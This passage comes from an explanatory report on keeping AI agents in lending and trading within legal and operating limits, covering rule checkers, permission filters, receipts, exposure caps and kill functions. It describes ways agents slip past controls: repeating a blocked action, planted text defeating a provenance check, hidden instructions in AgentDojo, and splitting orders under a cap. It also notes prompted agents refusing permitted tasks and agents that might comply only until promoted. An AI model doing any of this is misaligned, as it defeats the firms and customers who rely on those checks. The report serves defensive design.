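In another 17 retail tasks with hostile customers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Newer models would probably follow the rules more often even without Agent-C.

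The 100% refers only to the rules as the researchers encoded them, so it doesn't show that they encoded the right ones. The gains in success come partly from how success is defined, because an agent that completes a task by breaking a rule gets no credit. But the results show that strict enforcement doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

The main drawback was the added time. With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 480 seconds instead of 333, or 44% longer. An extra delay of about two and a half minutes is acceptable for a small-business loan but not for a card payment.

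Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the underlying data between the check and the action. That is a strong assumption for a multi-agent system. If the document reader can change the payee account after the check but before the release, the money could go to an account that was never checked. The lender would have to lock the payee details from the check until the money is sent.

ContrAgent is much faster because it translates the rules in advance and then tracks only what each rule still requires, without going back over the whole trace. Each rule combines an assumption about the agent's surroundings, such as that the screening service is working, with a guarantee about the agent's own behaviour. This helps show whether the agent or something around it was at fault.

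Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which has simulated customer service tasks in seven fields, including banking. They ran 40 tasks per field.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed: bank (average) | Forbidden tasks blocked: bank (average) | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 70% (91%) | 65% (32%) | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 58% (64%) | 100% (94%) | 0.9 seconds |
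| A second model judges each action | 42% (24%) | 100% (98%) | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 70% (90%) | 100% (98%) | 0.1 seconds |

Prompting blocked most forbidden tasks but also made the agent refuse many permitted ones. The prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints. With a smaller model, prompting's blocking rate fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

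ContrAgent did less well on recorded runs, catching about 75% of the unsafe ones. Xiao and colleagues found that it almost never misread an event. Its rules did not cover most of the unsafe runs it missed, so better software for checking the same rules would have made little difference.

Blocking a forbidden action can also come too late. If an agent gives an applicant wrong instructions before it uses any tool, a check on the final payment won't undo them. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that even a perfect checker can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the checker runs before every action that could be the agent's first departure from that procedure.

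The system turns the policy into a map of steps. A second language model tracks the conversation and gives the agent the next required step. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the average share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. The largest gain was in telecom, where the policy relies most on steps in a fixed order and the share rose from 19% to 61%. In retail, it rose only from 60% to 61%.

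POLICYGUIDE costs about $0.40 per conversation. It gives no guarantee, because a language model judges whether each step is complete. An agent can also get past it by immediately repeating a blocked action. Kang and colleagues warn against using it as the only control on high-stakes actions. The lender could use such a guide to help the agent through an application and still put a strict check before the release of funds.

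### Turning legal duties into checks

Kurz and Stricker (2026), in *Functional Architecture of European Electricity Trading Markets*, show what a legal duty can look like as a condition on a single order. An AI trading system may send an order only if Ω = 1, where:

Ω = T × U × P × R

Each factor is either 1 or 0, and a single 0 blocks the order. T is 1 if the market is still open for that order, U is 1 if the firm is an authorised participant, P is 1 if the firm may trade that product, and R is 1 if the order meets the active regulatory conditions.

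Kurz and Stricker distinguish legal permission to trade from permission to use a particular market. A firm must register with its national regulator before it makes reportable wholesale energy deals, but registration does not make it a member of an exchange. For power derivatives, it may also need admission to a clearing house. A system that stored these permissions as a single "may trade" setting could send orders that one of these bodies had never approved.

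The design is fail-closed, meaning the system does nothing unless Ω = 1, the predicted risk is within budget, and market conditions are good enough. Kurz and Stricker have not tested the design on market data, and they note that firms would have to update the encoded rules as the law changes.

R is the hardest factor to write. Checking a registration is a simple lookup, but the EU also bans manipulation of wholesale energy markets, and whether a series of orders is manipulative can depend on its purpose and its effect on prices. The equation allows for that ban but doesn't specify how to check whether orders violate it.

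Much legal text is hard to encode even when its purpose is clear. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) notes that regulations are written mainly for human readers, with nested exceptions and time conditions in ordinary prose. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) points out that some clauses bind a firm without requiring anything of its software. Trading rules can have a more regular structure. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) puts them in the form "if these conditions hold and someone takes this action, then this result should follow", which gives testers a list of cases to try.

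Language models can draft the translations, but the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for Agent-C from plain English, and in a retail test these rules produced the same results as handwritten ones. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, three of the four translations that the system accepted contained errors of meaning that produced no warning. Four is a small sample, but such errors are dangerous because the software then enforces the wrong rule exactly as written. *FormaFin* (2026) trains small models to turn the financial rules in loan agreements into formulas for a solver, and leaves regulatory ratios to future work.

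Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into English for a person to review. The lender should also test its formulas on traces that its compliance team has already judged, including awkward ones like the bakery's.

Some duties suit this treatment much better than others.

| Duty | How well it translates | The check, or the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Charge no more than the legal rate cap | Well | Compare two numbers before each offer |
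| Screen an applicant before releasing funds | Well | Evaluate the formula above |
| Let only authorised components release funds | Well | Look up the component's permission |
| Notify a refused applicant within 30 days | Well | Compare two dates |
| Give the true reasons for a refusal | Partly | A program can confirm that the notice contains reasons, but not easily that they drove the decision |
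| Avoid unjustified gaps in approval rates | Partly | A program can measure the gap, but not settle whether it is justified |
| Recommend only suitable products | Poorly | Suitability depends on a judgement about the customer's needs |
| Act in good faith | Poorly | Motives don't appear in a trace |

Limits, sequences and permissions are easier to turn into machine-checkable rules because they depend on events that the software already records. Fairness between groups is harder because it depends on many decisions at once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, explains that basic temporal logic can't express a rate over a moving period, though richer languages can. Even with a richer language, the software may find an unfair rate without finding a single decision to block. If the lender overturned refusals for one group until the gap in approval rates closed, it would be deciding applications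 by group, which could be unlawful discrimination.

For suitability and good faith, the lender can at least check the procedure. It could forbid a recommendation until a named employee has recorded a suitability review. The software would then confirm that a review was recorded, but the employee might have approved it without reading the file.

### What a checked trace proves

Runtime verification means checking a trace against a formal rule while the system runs. A pass proves that the recorded events satisfied the rule, but not that the record was complete or true.

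Even a logically sound rule can flag legitimate actions if the record lacks the events it requires, as Kekatos and colleagues show. They checked traces of past runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that agents read. One of their rules required an earlier approval for any financial action. In the banking tasks, their rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of legitimate runs. The traces contained no approvals, so the approval rule in effect flagged every payment.

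An attacker may also be able to write to the record. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checked where a payee's details had come from. One planted line of text defeated a simple version of the rule on 94–99% of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by accepting details only from the lookup that produced them. Similarly, the lender should accept a screening event only from the screening service, and never from an agent's message that the screening is done.

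A trace also cannot show that the facts in it are correct. A misread revenue figure can pass through every later step without breaking a rule.

A clean trace does not prove that the model will behave well next time. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes use model checking, which examines every state that a system can reach. This is rarely practical for agents built on language models, so researchers often use weaker checks. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), for example, checks individual messages between negotiating agents as they are sent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) adds that standard temporal logic gives only a yes or no, whereas the safety of an unpredictable agent is a matter of probability.

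Suppose the lender runs its system 300 times in testing without a breach. If the runs are independent and typical of real use, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs), at 95% confidence. At 20,000 payments a year, that rate would mean about 200 breaches.

A strict check before each release gives a much stronger guarantee, provided that every release has to pass through it and the record is accurate. But it doesn't guarantee that the model itself will follow the rule. The orchestrator might try to pay unscreened applicants every day, and the completed payments would still show no violations, so the lender should also count the attempts that the check blocked.

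## Controlling what each agent is authorised to do

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its authority is what the firm permits it to do in the current circumstances. The lender's orchestrator can pay any sum to any account because its payment tool accepts any valid instruction. Its authority should be much narrower, and the lender should be able to reduce it immediately when something goes wrong.

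### Two filters

In September 2026, three researchers at Santander put this distinction into a formula. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose ARIA, a plan for governing groups of AI components in finance. One part of it limits what each agent may do:

EDS = A_F(C_F(D))

D is the set of all actions the agent could take. The filter C_F removes actions that the firm always prohibits, leaving a smaller set, D′. The filter A_F then removes actions that the agent is not currently allowed to take, given its role, its approved authority and the risk of the situation. The remainder is the effective decision space (EDS), the set of actions the agent may take without escalating to a person.

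Suppose the orchestrator in the lender's Dublin office may pay out up to €10,000 on an approved loan.

| Proposed action | In D′? | In the EDS? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €8,000 on an approved loan | Yes | Yes | The orchestrator pays |
| Pay €25,000 on an approved loan | Yes | No | A loan officer decides |
| Pay €8,000 the day after an error led the lender to suspend the orchestrator's authority | Yes | No | A loan officer decides |
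| Pay an applicant who has not passed sanctions screening | No | No | The software refuses, whoever asks |

The lender needs two filters because a person can approve an escalated action but not a prohibited one. If a single list covered both, an overloaded loan officer could approve a payment to an unscreened applicant. The formula doesn't determine which actions belong on which list, so the lender's compliance team has to decide.

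### Five levels of autonomy

ARIA also has five levels of autonomy, from review of every output to review after the fact.

| Level | How the agent works | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| L0, supervised | A person reviews every output before it takes effect | New or high-stakes decisions without precedent |
| L1, assisted | The agent proposes an action with its full reasoning, and a person approves it within a set time | Decisions above a set level of importance |
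| L2, monitored | The agent acts alone within tight limits, under real-time monitoring, and escalates automatically when it reaches a limit | Narrowly bounded tasks |
| L3, delegated | The agent acts alone within broad limits, and people audit it periodically | Stable areas with a long record of compliance |
| L4, autonomous | People review exceptions and audit actions afterwards | Well-understood areas with little risk of catastrophe |

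De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call this a simplification for executives. In daily use, they would describe an agent's authority by eight features, including the scope of its decisions, whether anyone can reverse them, how quickly a person can intervene and how critical its tools are. The firm should not average these features into one score, because an agent with access to payments needs strict controls even if it handles no sensitive data and rarely changes.

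An agent can move to a higher level of authority only if a person approves and documents the upgrade. Important upgrades also need independent validation. The firm should have evidence from stress tests or simulated attacks and a way to reverse the change, and conditions in that area of business should be stable. The new authority lapses after a set period unless the firm recertifies the agent.

An agent can lose authority much more easily than it can gain it. A violation, a drift in the overall pattern of its decisions or repeated attempts to approach a limit can trigger an immediate downgrade or suspension. This is reasonable because the delay caused by an unnecessary downgrade is minor compared with the money that could be lost through an undeserved upgrade.

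A good record can still mislead, because a thousand correct payments of €500 provide little evidence about payments of €50,000, which attract more determined fraudsters. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest that the levels give agents an incentive to comply, since good conduct can bring more autonomy. It is unclear why this would influence a language model unless its training rewarded autonomy, and an agent that did respond to the incentive might behave well only until it was promoted.

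Nobody has yet shown that such levels of authority reduce harm enough to justify their drawbacks. The proposed test would compare similar areas of business with and without bounded authority, deliberately introduce faults, and count the violations, false alarms, customer delays and extra work.

### Identity, access and enforcement points

An agent may have access to far more than it is authorised to use. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a 2026 research paper on cyber resilience by the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) and a Cambridge-based initiative on digital regulation, distinguishes between capability, access and intended authority. The paper is neither guidance nor a statement of DFSA policy. Its chapter on authority covers five connected areas of control, as well as human roles and evidence that the controls work. The paper focuses on the deployed system rather than the model: what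 the system can access, what authority it holds and which critical operations it can affect.

The principle of least privilege, an old one in computer security, is to give each component only the permissions its job requires, so that what it can do stays close to what it is authorised to do. The credit scorer needs an applicant's figures but not the payment tool. An attacker who took control of the scorer could falsify scores but not send money.

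The payment service must identify which agent is calling before it can apply different permissions. If all five components share one login, the service can't set separate limits, and its log records only that "the lending system" made a payment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two linked identities for agents in finance: one for the person who grants the authority, and a separate, verifiable one for the agent. These let a firm establish who is acting, on whose behalf and with what authority. ARIA's smallest version starts with a register of each agent's identity, version, owner and purpose. A matrix then lists what each agent may do, by workflow, tool, type of data and jurisdiction.

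An identity service can also become a shared weakness. The DFSA paper warns that a firm's different suppliers may rely on the same one without the firm realising it.

An enforcement point is where the software checks an action and allows or blocks it. In ARIA, possible enforcement points include the orchestrator, the gateway to an agent's tools, the transaction system and the service that collects human approvals. A check is harder to bypass the closer it is to where the action takes effect. For example, a check in the orchestrator misses payments that don't pass through it, such as those from an old script left running by mistake, but a check in the payment service covers them.

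Complete mediation means that every action must pass a check. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Complete mediation is hard to confirm, because a bypassed check leaves no entry in its own log. The lender could compare that log with its bank statements. If the statements show 412 payments and the log shows 409 approvals, three payments bypassed the check.

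### When two sound permissions combine badly

Complete mediation does not help if every check asks the wrong question. Suppose the Dublin office gives two agents these permissions:

- the document reader may edit a borrower's payee details when a document gives new ones;
- the orchestrator may pay up to €10,000 to any payee on file.

Each permission is sensible. The document reader can't move money, and the orchestrator can't choose where the money goes.

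A fraudster forges a letter to the lender from a borrower who receives her loan in instalments. The letter gives a new bank account, which the document reader enters in her file. The next morning, the orchestrator sends her €9,800 instalment to the payee on file, which is now the fraudster's account. Both agents stay within their permissions, but together they pay a new payee that nobody has reviewed.

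The payment permission relied on an unstated assumption that someone had reviewed every payee on file. This was true while employees maintained the file, but it became false when the document reader gained permission to edit it. Nobody changed the payment permission, so reviewing it alone would reveal nothing new. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues include such chains among six ways in which individually valid controls can fail together. The DFSA paper similarly tests whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions.

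To find such chains before a fraudster does, the lender can list every field that one agent edits and another relies on when it acts. ARIA includes a map of these dependencies, which covers shared data and tools as well as direct delegation.

The traditional remedy is separation of duties, under which nobody completes a risky transaction alone. The lender lacks this protection even though one agent edits payees and another pays them, because the orchestrator never reviews the edit. The lender needs a third permission, to approve payees, that neither agent holds. Every edit would set the payee's status to "pending", and the payment service would block payments to anyone with that status.

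An employee would then call the borrower on a number that was on file before the letter arrived. Phone numbers need the same protection, because a fraudster who could change the number on file would receive the call. Another AI agent could approve payees more cheaply than an employee, but one that used the same language model as the first would probably accept the same forgery.

The lender can also make permissions shrink as agents pass them on. Let P₀ be what a loan officer authorises, and let R₁ and R₂ be the actions allowed by the restrictions added at the next two steps. The permissions at each step are then:

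P₁ = P₀ ∩ R₁ and P₂ = P₁ ∩ R₂

The symbol ∩ means "only what is in both sets", so no agent can pass on more than it received. Tang and colleagues cite macaroons, a 2014 design for digital credentials that works this way. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a condition before passing it on, but removing an earlier one would invalidate the credential's cryptographic signature.

At the lender, the loan officer's approval could create a credential that permits payment of up to €10,000 on one loan, to the account ending 4471, by Friday. The orchestrator could reduce the limit to €9,800 and move the deadline to noon today when passing the credential to a payment agent. If the document reader then entered the fraudster's account, the payment service would reject the payment because the credential would still permit payment only to the account ending 4471.

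The credential needs to name the account, because a credential to pay "the payee on file" could be narrowed correctly at every step and still allow a payment to the fraudster. In this fraud, the document reader changed data that the orchestrator relied on, without delegating anything. Narrowing permissions works best against direct requests. For example, if the pricing agent, which isn't allowed to send offers, asks the orchestrator to send one, the orchestrator has to refuse if it can act only with the permissions attached to the request.

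An agent's authority should also expire. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four regulators, notes that the limits of an agent's authority can become unclear as it keeps working after its first instruction. It gives the example of a task to find a mortgage, which ends once the customer has one.

### Permission for one exact action

SAGE-Fin, which Tang and colleagues published in August 2026, combines several of these ideas and is designed for cases in which an agent has correct information but no permission to act on it. For instance, an accurate fee schedule doesn't authorise a chatbot to promise a particular customer a listed fee, nor does money set aside for a trade authorise an agent to make the trade.

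If the lender used SAGE-Fin for the €9,800 instalment, a program with fixed rules would first turn the orchestrator's proposal into a structured record with a type, such as "loan payment". The type determines the evidence required, which might include a signed agreement, a closed fraud check and an approved payee. The record also specifies the scope of the action, the authority requested and any forbidden effects. The program rejects proposals it can't put into this form.

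SAGE-Fin then records any required evidence that is missing, out of date or invalid as "coverage debt". Some debt blocks the action, and some only reduces what the agent may do. In one example, an agent proposes a trade with a current price but no estimate of slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price actually paid, so SAGE-Fin allows only a simulated trade. Without an explicit record of the gap, a language model might write confidently without mentioning it.

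Next, SAGE-Fin calculates how much authority is available. It starts with the normal limit for that type of action and applies further limits based on the coverage debt, the state of the account and, where relevant, market conditions. The strictest limit applies, so an excellent credit score can't make up for an unapproved payee, as it could under weighted averaging.

If the action passes, SAGE-Fin issues a receipt. The receipt contains a hash of the payment instruction, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters even one character. The receipt also names the borrower and includes a limit, an expiry time and the conditions that must still hold when the orchestrator uses it. Only a receipt of the right type can authorise the payment, so a record that the lender has reserved the money, or that the payment passed a test, is not enough.

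SAGE-Fin checks everything again at payment. If someone has changed the account in the instruction since the receipt was issued, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails. If the account was changed before the receipt was issued, the hash would match the fraudster's account, but the missing payee approval would already have blocked the payment as coverage debt. The lender therefore needs both the evidence requirement and the exact receipt.

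The prototype does not stop an agent from using the same receipt twice for the same instruction. The lender could therefore send the €9,800 twice, with a valid receipt each time. Preventing this would require a ledger that marks a receipt as used in the same indivisible step as the payment.

Tang and colleagues prove that, under SAGE-Fin's rules, no sequence of proposals, evidence and progress records can cause a controlled action without a valid receipt. The proof assumes complete mediation and trustworthy software, clocks and data. Because the result is a safety property, it doesn't guarantee that a payment will ever go through.

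### What the SAGE-Fin tests measure

Tang and colleagues compiled 616 test cases. They prepared 28 individually, used 12 to pair types of receipt with types of action, and generated 576 by varying conditions such as the age of the data, market stress and position size. A reference version of SAGE-Fin gave the expected decision in every case, and the prototype's approvals and rejections matched it in all 616. The prototype also passed 22 automated tests of selected functions.

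The full rules reject 587 of the 616 cases. The researchers also ran four simpler sets of rules to see how many of those 587 each would approve.

| Rules | Approved, out of 587 |
|---|---|
| Instructions in ordinary language, represented by a simple stand-in | 296 |
| Fixed checklist | 294 |
| Check for prohibited wording and the presence of evidence | 296 |
| Receipts checked when issued but not when used | 61 |
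| Full SAGE-Fin | 0 |

The 61 approvals show what a second check can add. For example, eight receipts were valid when issued, but the full rules rejected all eight at the time of use because conditions had worsened. The zero in the last row is true by definition, because that row compares the full rules with their own rejections.

The paper describes these results as conformance, not safety accuracy. Conformance means that the software follows its specification, while safety accuracy would mean that its decisions are right by a standard its designers did not write. The same team wrote the rules, the cases and the expected answers, and fitted the prototype to the same catalogue. If the team had forgotten to require sanctions screening, the expected answers would have allowed payments to unscreened applicants, and the prototype could still have scored 616 out of 616.

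The cases also use structured data rather than language model output, so they don't show how often SAGE-Fin would miscategorise a real agent's proposal and request the wrong evidence.

Three earlier production failures show that the problem is real, though not how common it is. All three come from the customer service system that a digital-asset platform used before SAGE-Fin:

- The agent gave a customer the same correct answer about resetting identity verification a second time, although the conversation had moved on and the first answer had not resolved the problem.
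- It quoted a fee for a customer's account from a general schedule, without current evidence of that customer's fee tier.
- It moved a repeated enquiry about a restricted country to the next step without the information needed to route it to a person.

A second analyst confirmed that the old system caught none of the three failures. The platform allowed the researchers to disclose only these three, so they are not a representative sample. SAGE-Fin did not process any of them, and the researchers worked out afterwards what it should have done.

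SAGE-Fin's check on replies to customers later ran on real requests at the platform. An operational team independent of the developers reviewed it and was strongly positive about its usefulness and fit with the work. Users were also strongly positive. But the platform did not release figures for requests, correct blocks, mistaken blocks or delays, so outsiders cannot judge how well the check worked. The controls on transactions, which matter most to the lender, have run only as prototypes.

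### Customers' own agents

Customers also use agents that the firm has not authorised. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that large US banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their instructions.

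The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is fairly weak. Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, says in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) that he receives a daily count of blocked agents and that it is "not many".

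A customer who shares her password with an agent violates least privilege, because the agent can then do everything she can do online. The bank may see only her login, and Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. The customer may also lose some protection. A banking source told Dunya News that a transaction doesn't count as unauthorised if she shared her credentials.

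Morgan Stanley has blocked outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called letting in just any outside agent "just too risky" for clients and the bank. But bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents. Most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it, which lets an agent see balances but not move money. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already have this access.

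British regulators are addressing the companies that offer these agents. On 30 October, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) announced a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November, with expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation, meaning a licence rather than permission for a single action. Some products may need a licence at launch, and others only as they develop.

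The lender faces the same problem on a small scale when an applicant's accountant uses an agent to complete her loan application. If the applicant shares her login, the agent can change her payee details, and the lender's records will show that she did it. The lender could instead issue the agent its own login, which would let it fill in that application and answer questions about it, but not change the payee details. This login would expire on the day of the loan decision.

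## Setting operating limits and stopping the system

Permissions determine whether an agent may take a particular action, but many permitted actions can add up to a large loss. Suppose the lender's document reader starts recording annual revenue as monthly revenue one morning. By lunchtime, the orchestrator could release 60 loans of $40,000, each within its authority, for a total of $2.4 million lent to businesses that may be unable to repay it.

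An operating limit is a fixed bound on size, rate, loss or scope that software outside the AI components enforces. A cap of $500,000 in new loans per day would have stopped the orchestrator after twelve loans, even if nobody yet knew what was wrong.

### Why trading came first

Brokers faced this problem long before lenders did. By 2010, automated systems were sending orders to exchanges within thousandths of a second. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the market access rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

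Trading also suits numerical limits unusually well, because every order has a price and a quantity and the firm learns within seconds whether it went through. Lenders get feedback much more slowly. Trading rules are therefore a good model for limiting how much a system does and how fast, but they are less helpful for judging whether its decisions are sound.

### The American market access rule

Rule 15c3-5 has applied since July 2011 to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. Before then, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity without any checks on their orders. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker needs controls "reasonably designed" to:

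- reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates;
- restrict trading systems to people and accounts that the broker has authorised;
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The first two controls act before an order reaches the market. The SEC considered controls inadequate if they acted only afterwards, because a fast system can do most of its damage before anyone sees a report.

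The broker must also keep "direct and exclusive control" of its financial limits. The SEC wrote this with customers in mind, since a limit does not constrain a customer who can raise it. The same reasoning applies to an AI trading agent and its supplier. SEC staff allow brokers to use other firms' risk tools if the broker investigates them properly and keeps exclusive control, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists letting a trading platform set a firm's financial thresholds among common failings.

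At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### The European standard and its application to AI

The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a technical standard the European Commission adopted in July 2016. It covers investment firms that trade by algorithm and is more detailed than the American rule.

| Stage | What the firm must do |
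|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from live trading; set limits on its orders, its positions, and the number of instruments and trading venues it uses |
| Before each order | Block orders outside a set price range or above a maximum value or volume; cap the number of messages sent |
| During trading | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee re-enables it |
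| In an emergency | Immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet traded |
| Every year | Assess the systems and controls, and stress-test them at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |

The emergency power to withdraw orders is called the kill function. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset, though the firm does not need one button connected to everything. To cancel only one algorithm's orders, the firm must know which algorithm sent each order, which a shared login would hide. The kill function can't undo completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever it bought before the stop.

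A firm can send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how the existing rules apply to it. The briefing treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any detail of an order beyond where to send it, even if a person approves the order. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve everything an agent proposes.

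The briefing also covers AI that never sends an order itself. For example, one agent might read the news and produce a "buy" signal, which an ordinary program turns into an order. ESMA names generative AI among the technologies that can produce such signals, and asks firms to consider the signals' risks when they design their pre-trade limits. If an outside supplier runs the algorithm, the firm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

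ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which are mandatory, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A soft block warns the trader as an order approaches a limit, and the trader may override it. A hard block stops the order, and the trader must not be able to get round it, for instance by splitting the order into smaller ones. A goal-seeking agent might split an order without intending to evade a control. For example, if it has to buy €6 million of shares and the software rejects orders over €5 million, it could send two orders of €3 million.

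### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router failed on 1 August 2012, just over a year after the market access rule began to apply to it. The router ran ordinary program code, but the failure is relevant to systems with several components.

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's router split each customer's order, called the parent, into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter this function used to detect when a parent order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards.

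Orders for a new trading programme activated the old function on 1 August. Without its counter, the function kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that they were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

The router generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million fine settled the first case the SEC brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

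The SEC found several missing controls:

- Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders automatically. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.
- The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades and gave no automatic alerts. Employees had to watch it and remember the limits, which it didn't display. It also lagged when trading was heavy.
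- Nothing adequately compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- Employees had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while it kept trading.

They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight also missed an early warning. From about 8 a.m., its system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

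Knight already had some of the technology it needed, since one trading group had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies. Its compliance staff had assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

ESMA now expects firms to apply limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent. Checking the total would have addressed Knight's problem, because each child order could look normal by itself.

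### Adding up exposure across agents

Limits on individual agents have the same weakness. Take an invented trading desk with four AI agents. Each may hold up to €2 million of any one share, and the desk as a whole may hold €5 million. All four receive the same signal and buy the same share:

4 × €2 million = €8 million

The desk is €3 million over its limit, although every agent is within its own. Such breaches may not be rare, because even models from different suppliers nearly always agreed in Zhang's trading records.

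The desk could limit each agent to €1.25 million, so that four full positions total €5 million. This is simple and safe, but when only one agent finds a good trade, €3.75 million of the desk's capacity goes unused.

A shared total makes better use of the limit, but it is easy to build badly. If all four agents check the total at the same moment, each reads zero and is free to buy. The software has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. The first two agents then reserve €2 million each, the third can reserve only €1 million, and the fourth gets nothing. As RTS 6 requires, the total must also include orders that have not yet traded, which Knight's position limits left out.

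Purchases and sales should not simply cancel out in this total. Knight's unwanted long and short positions added up to about $6.65 billion, but the net figure was only $350 million. A limit on the net figure would have missed most of the danger, because the stocks Knight held long and those it had sold short could move in different directions.

One person might apply to the lender through four companies and receive $80,000 for each. The lender therefore has to group loans by owner as well as by borrower when it calculates the shared total.

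### How far a late stop overshoots

A system that stops only after it breaches a limit will go some way past it. The most it can overshoot is:

orders per second × value of each order × seconds until it stops

Suppose a system sends 50 orders a second, each worth €2,000, and stops three seconds after the breach:

50 × €2,000 × 3 = €300,000

The actual overshoot may be smaller because some orders may go unfilled. The desk would have to trigger the stop at €4.7 million to stay within €5 million.

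Human reaction times make the overshoot much larger. Under RTS 6, an alert may take up to five seconds, during which this system could send another €500,000 of orders. If an employee then needs a minute to read the alert and press the button, the overshoot could reach €6.5 million, more than the desk's entire limit.

A pre-trade check can stop an order from taking a position over its limit, but it can't cap losses, because a holding can lose value without the system sending an order. A €5 million holding that falls by 6%, for example, loses €300,000. Loss limits therefore need a margin for further losses that could occur before the firm reacts, and that margin is hard to estimate in a fast market.

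### Handing control to a simpler system

Control engineers have a design called Simplex for keeping a system within safe limits. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers understand and trust. A switch monitors the system and gives control to the simple controller when the complex one brings the system too close to a safety boundary. The Boeing 777 similarly uses older, well-proven control rules as a backup for its more advanced ones.

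The switch has to act while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Let S be the set of safe states, and R the smaller set from which the simple controller can keep the system in S. The complex controller keeps control only if every state the system could reach before the next check is in R. On the trading desk, S might include every position up to €5 million, while R includes only those up to €4.7 million.

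Financial firms could build rough equivalents.

| Activity | Complex controller | When to switch | Simple controller |
|---|---|---|---|
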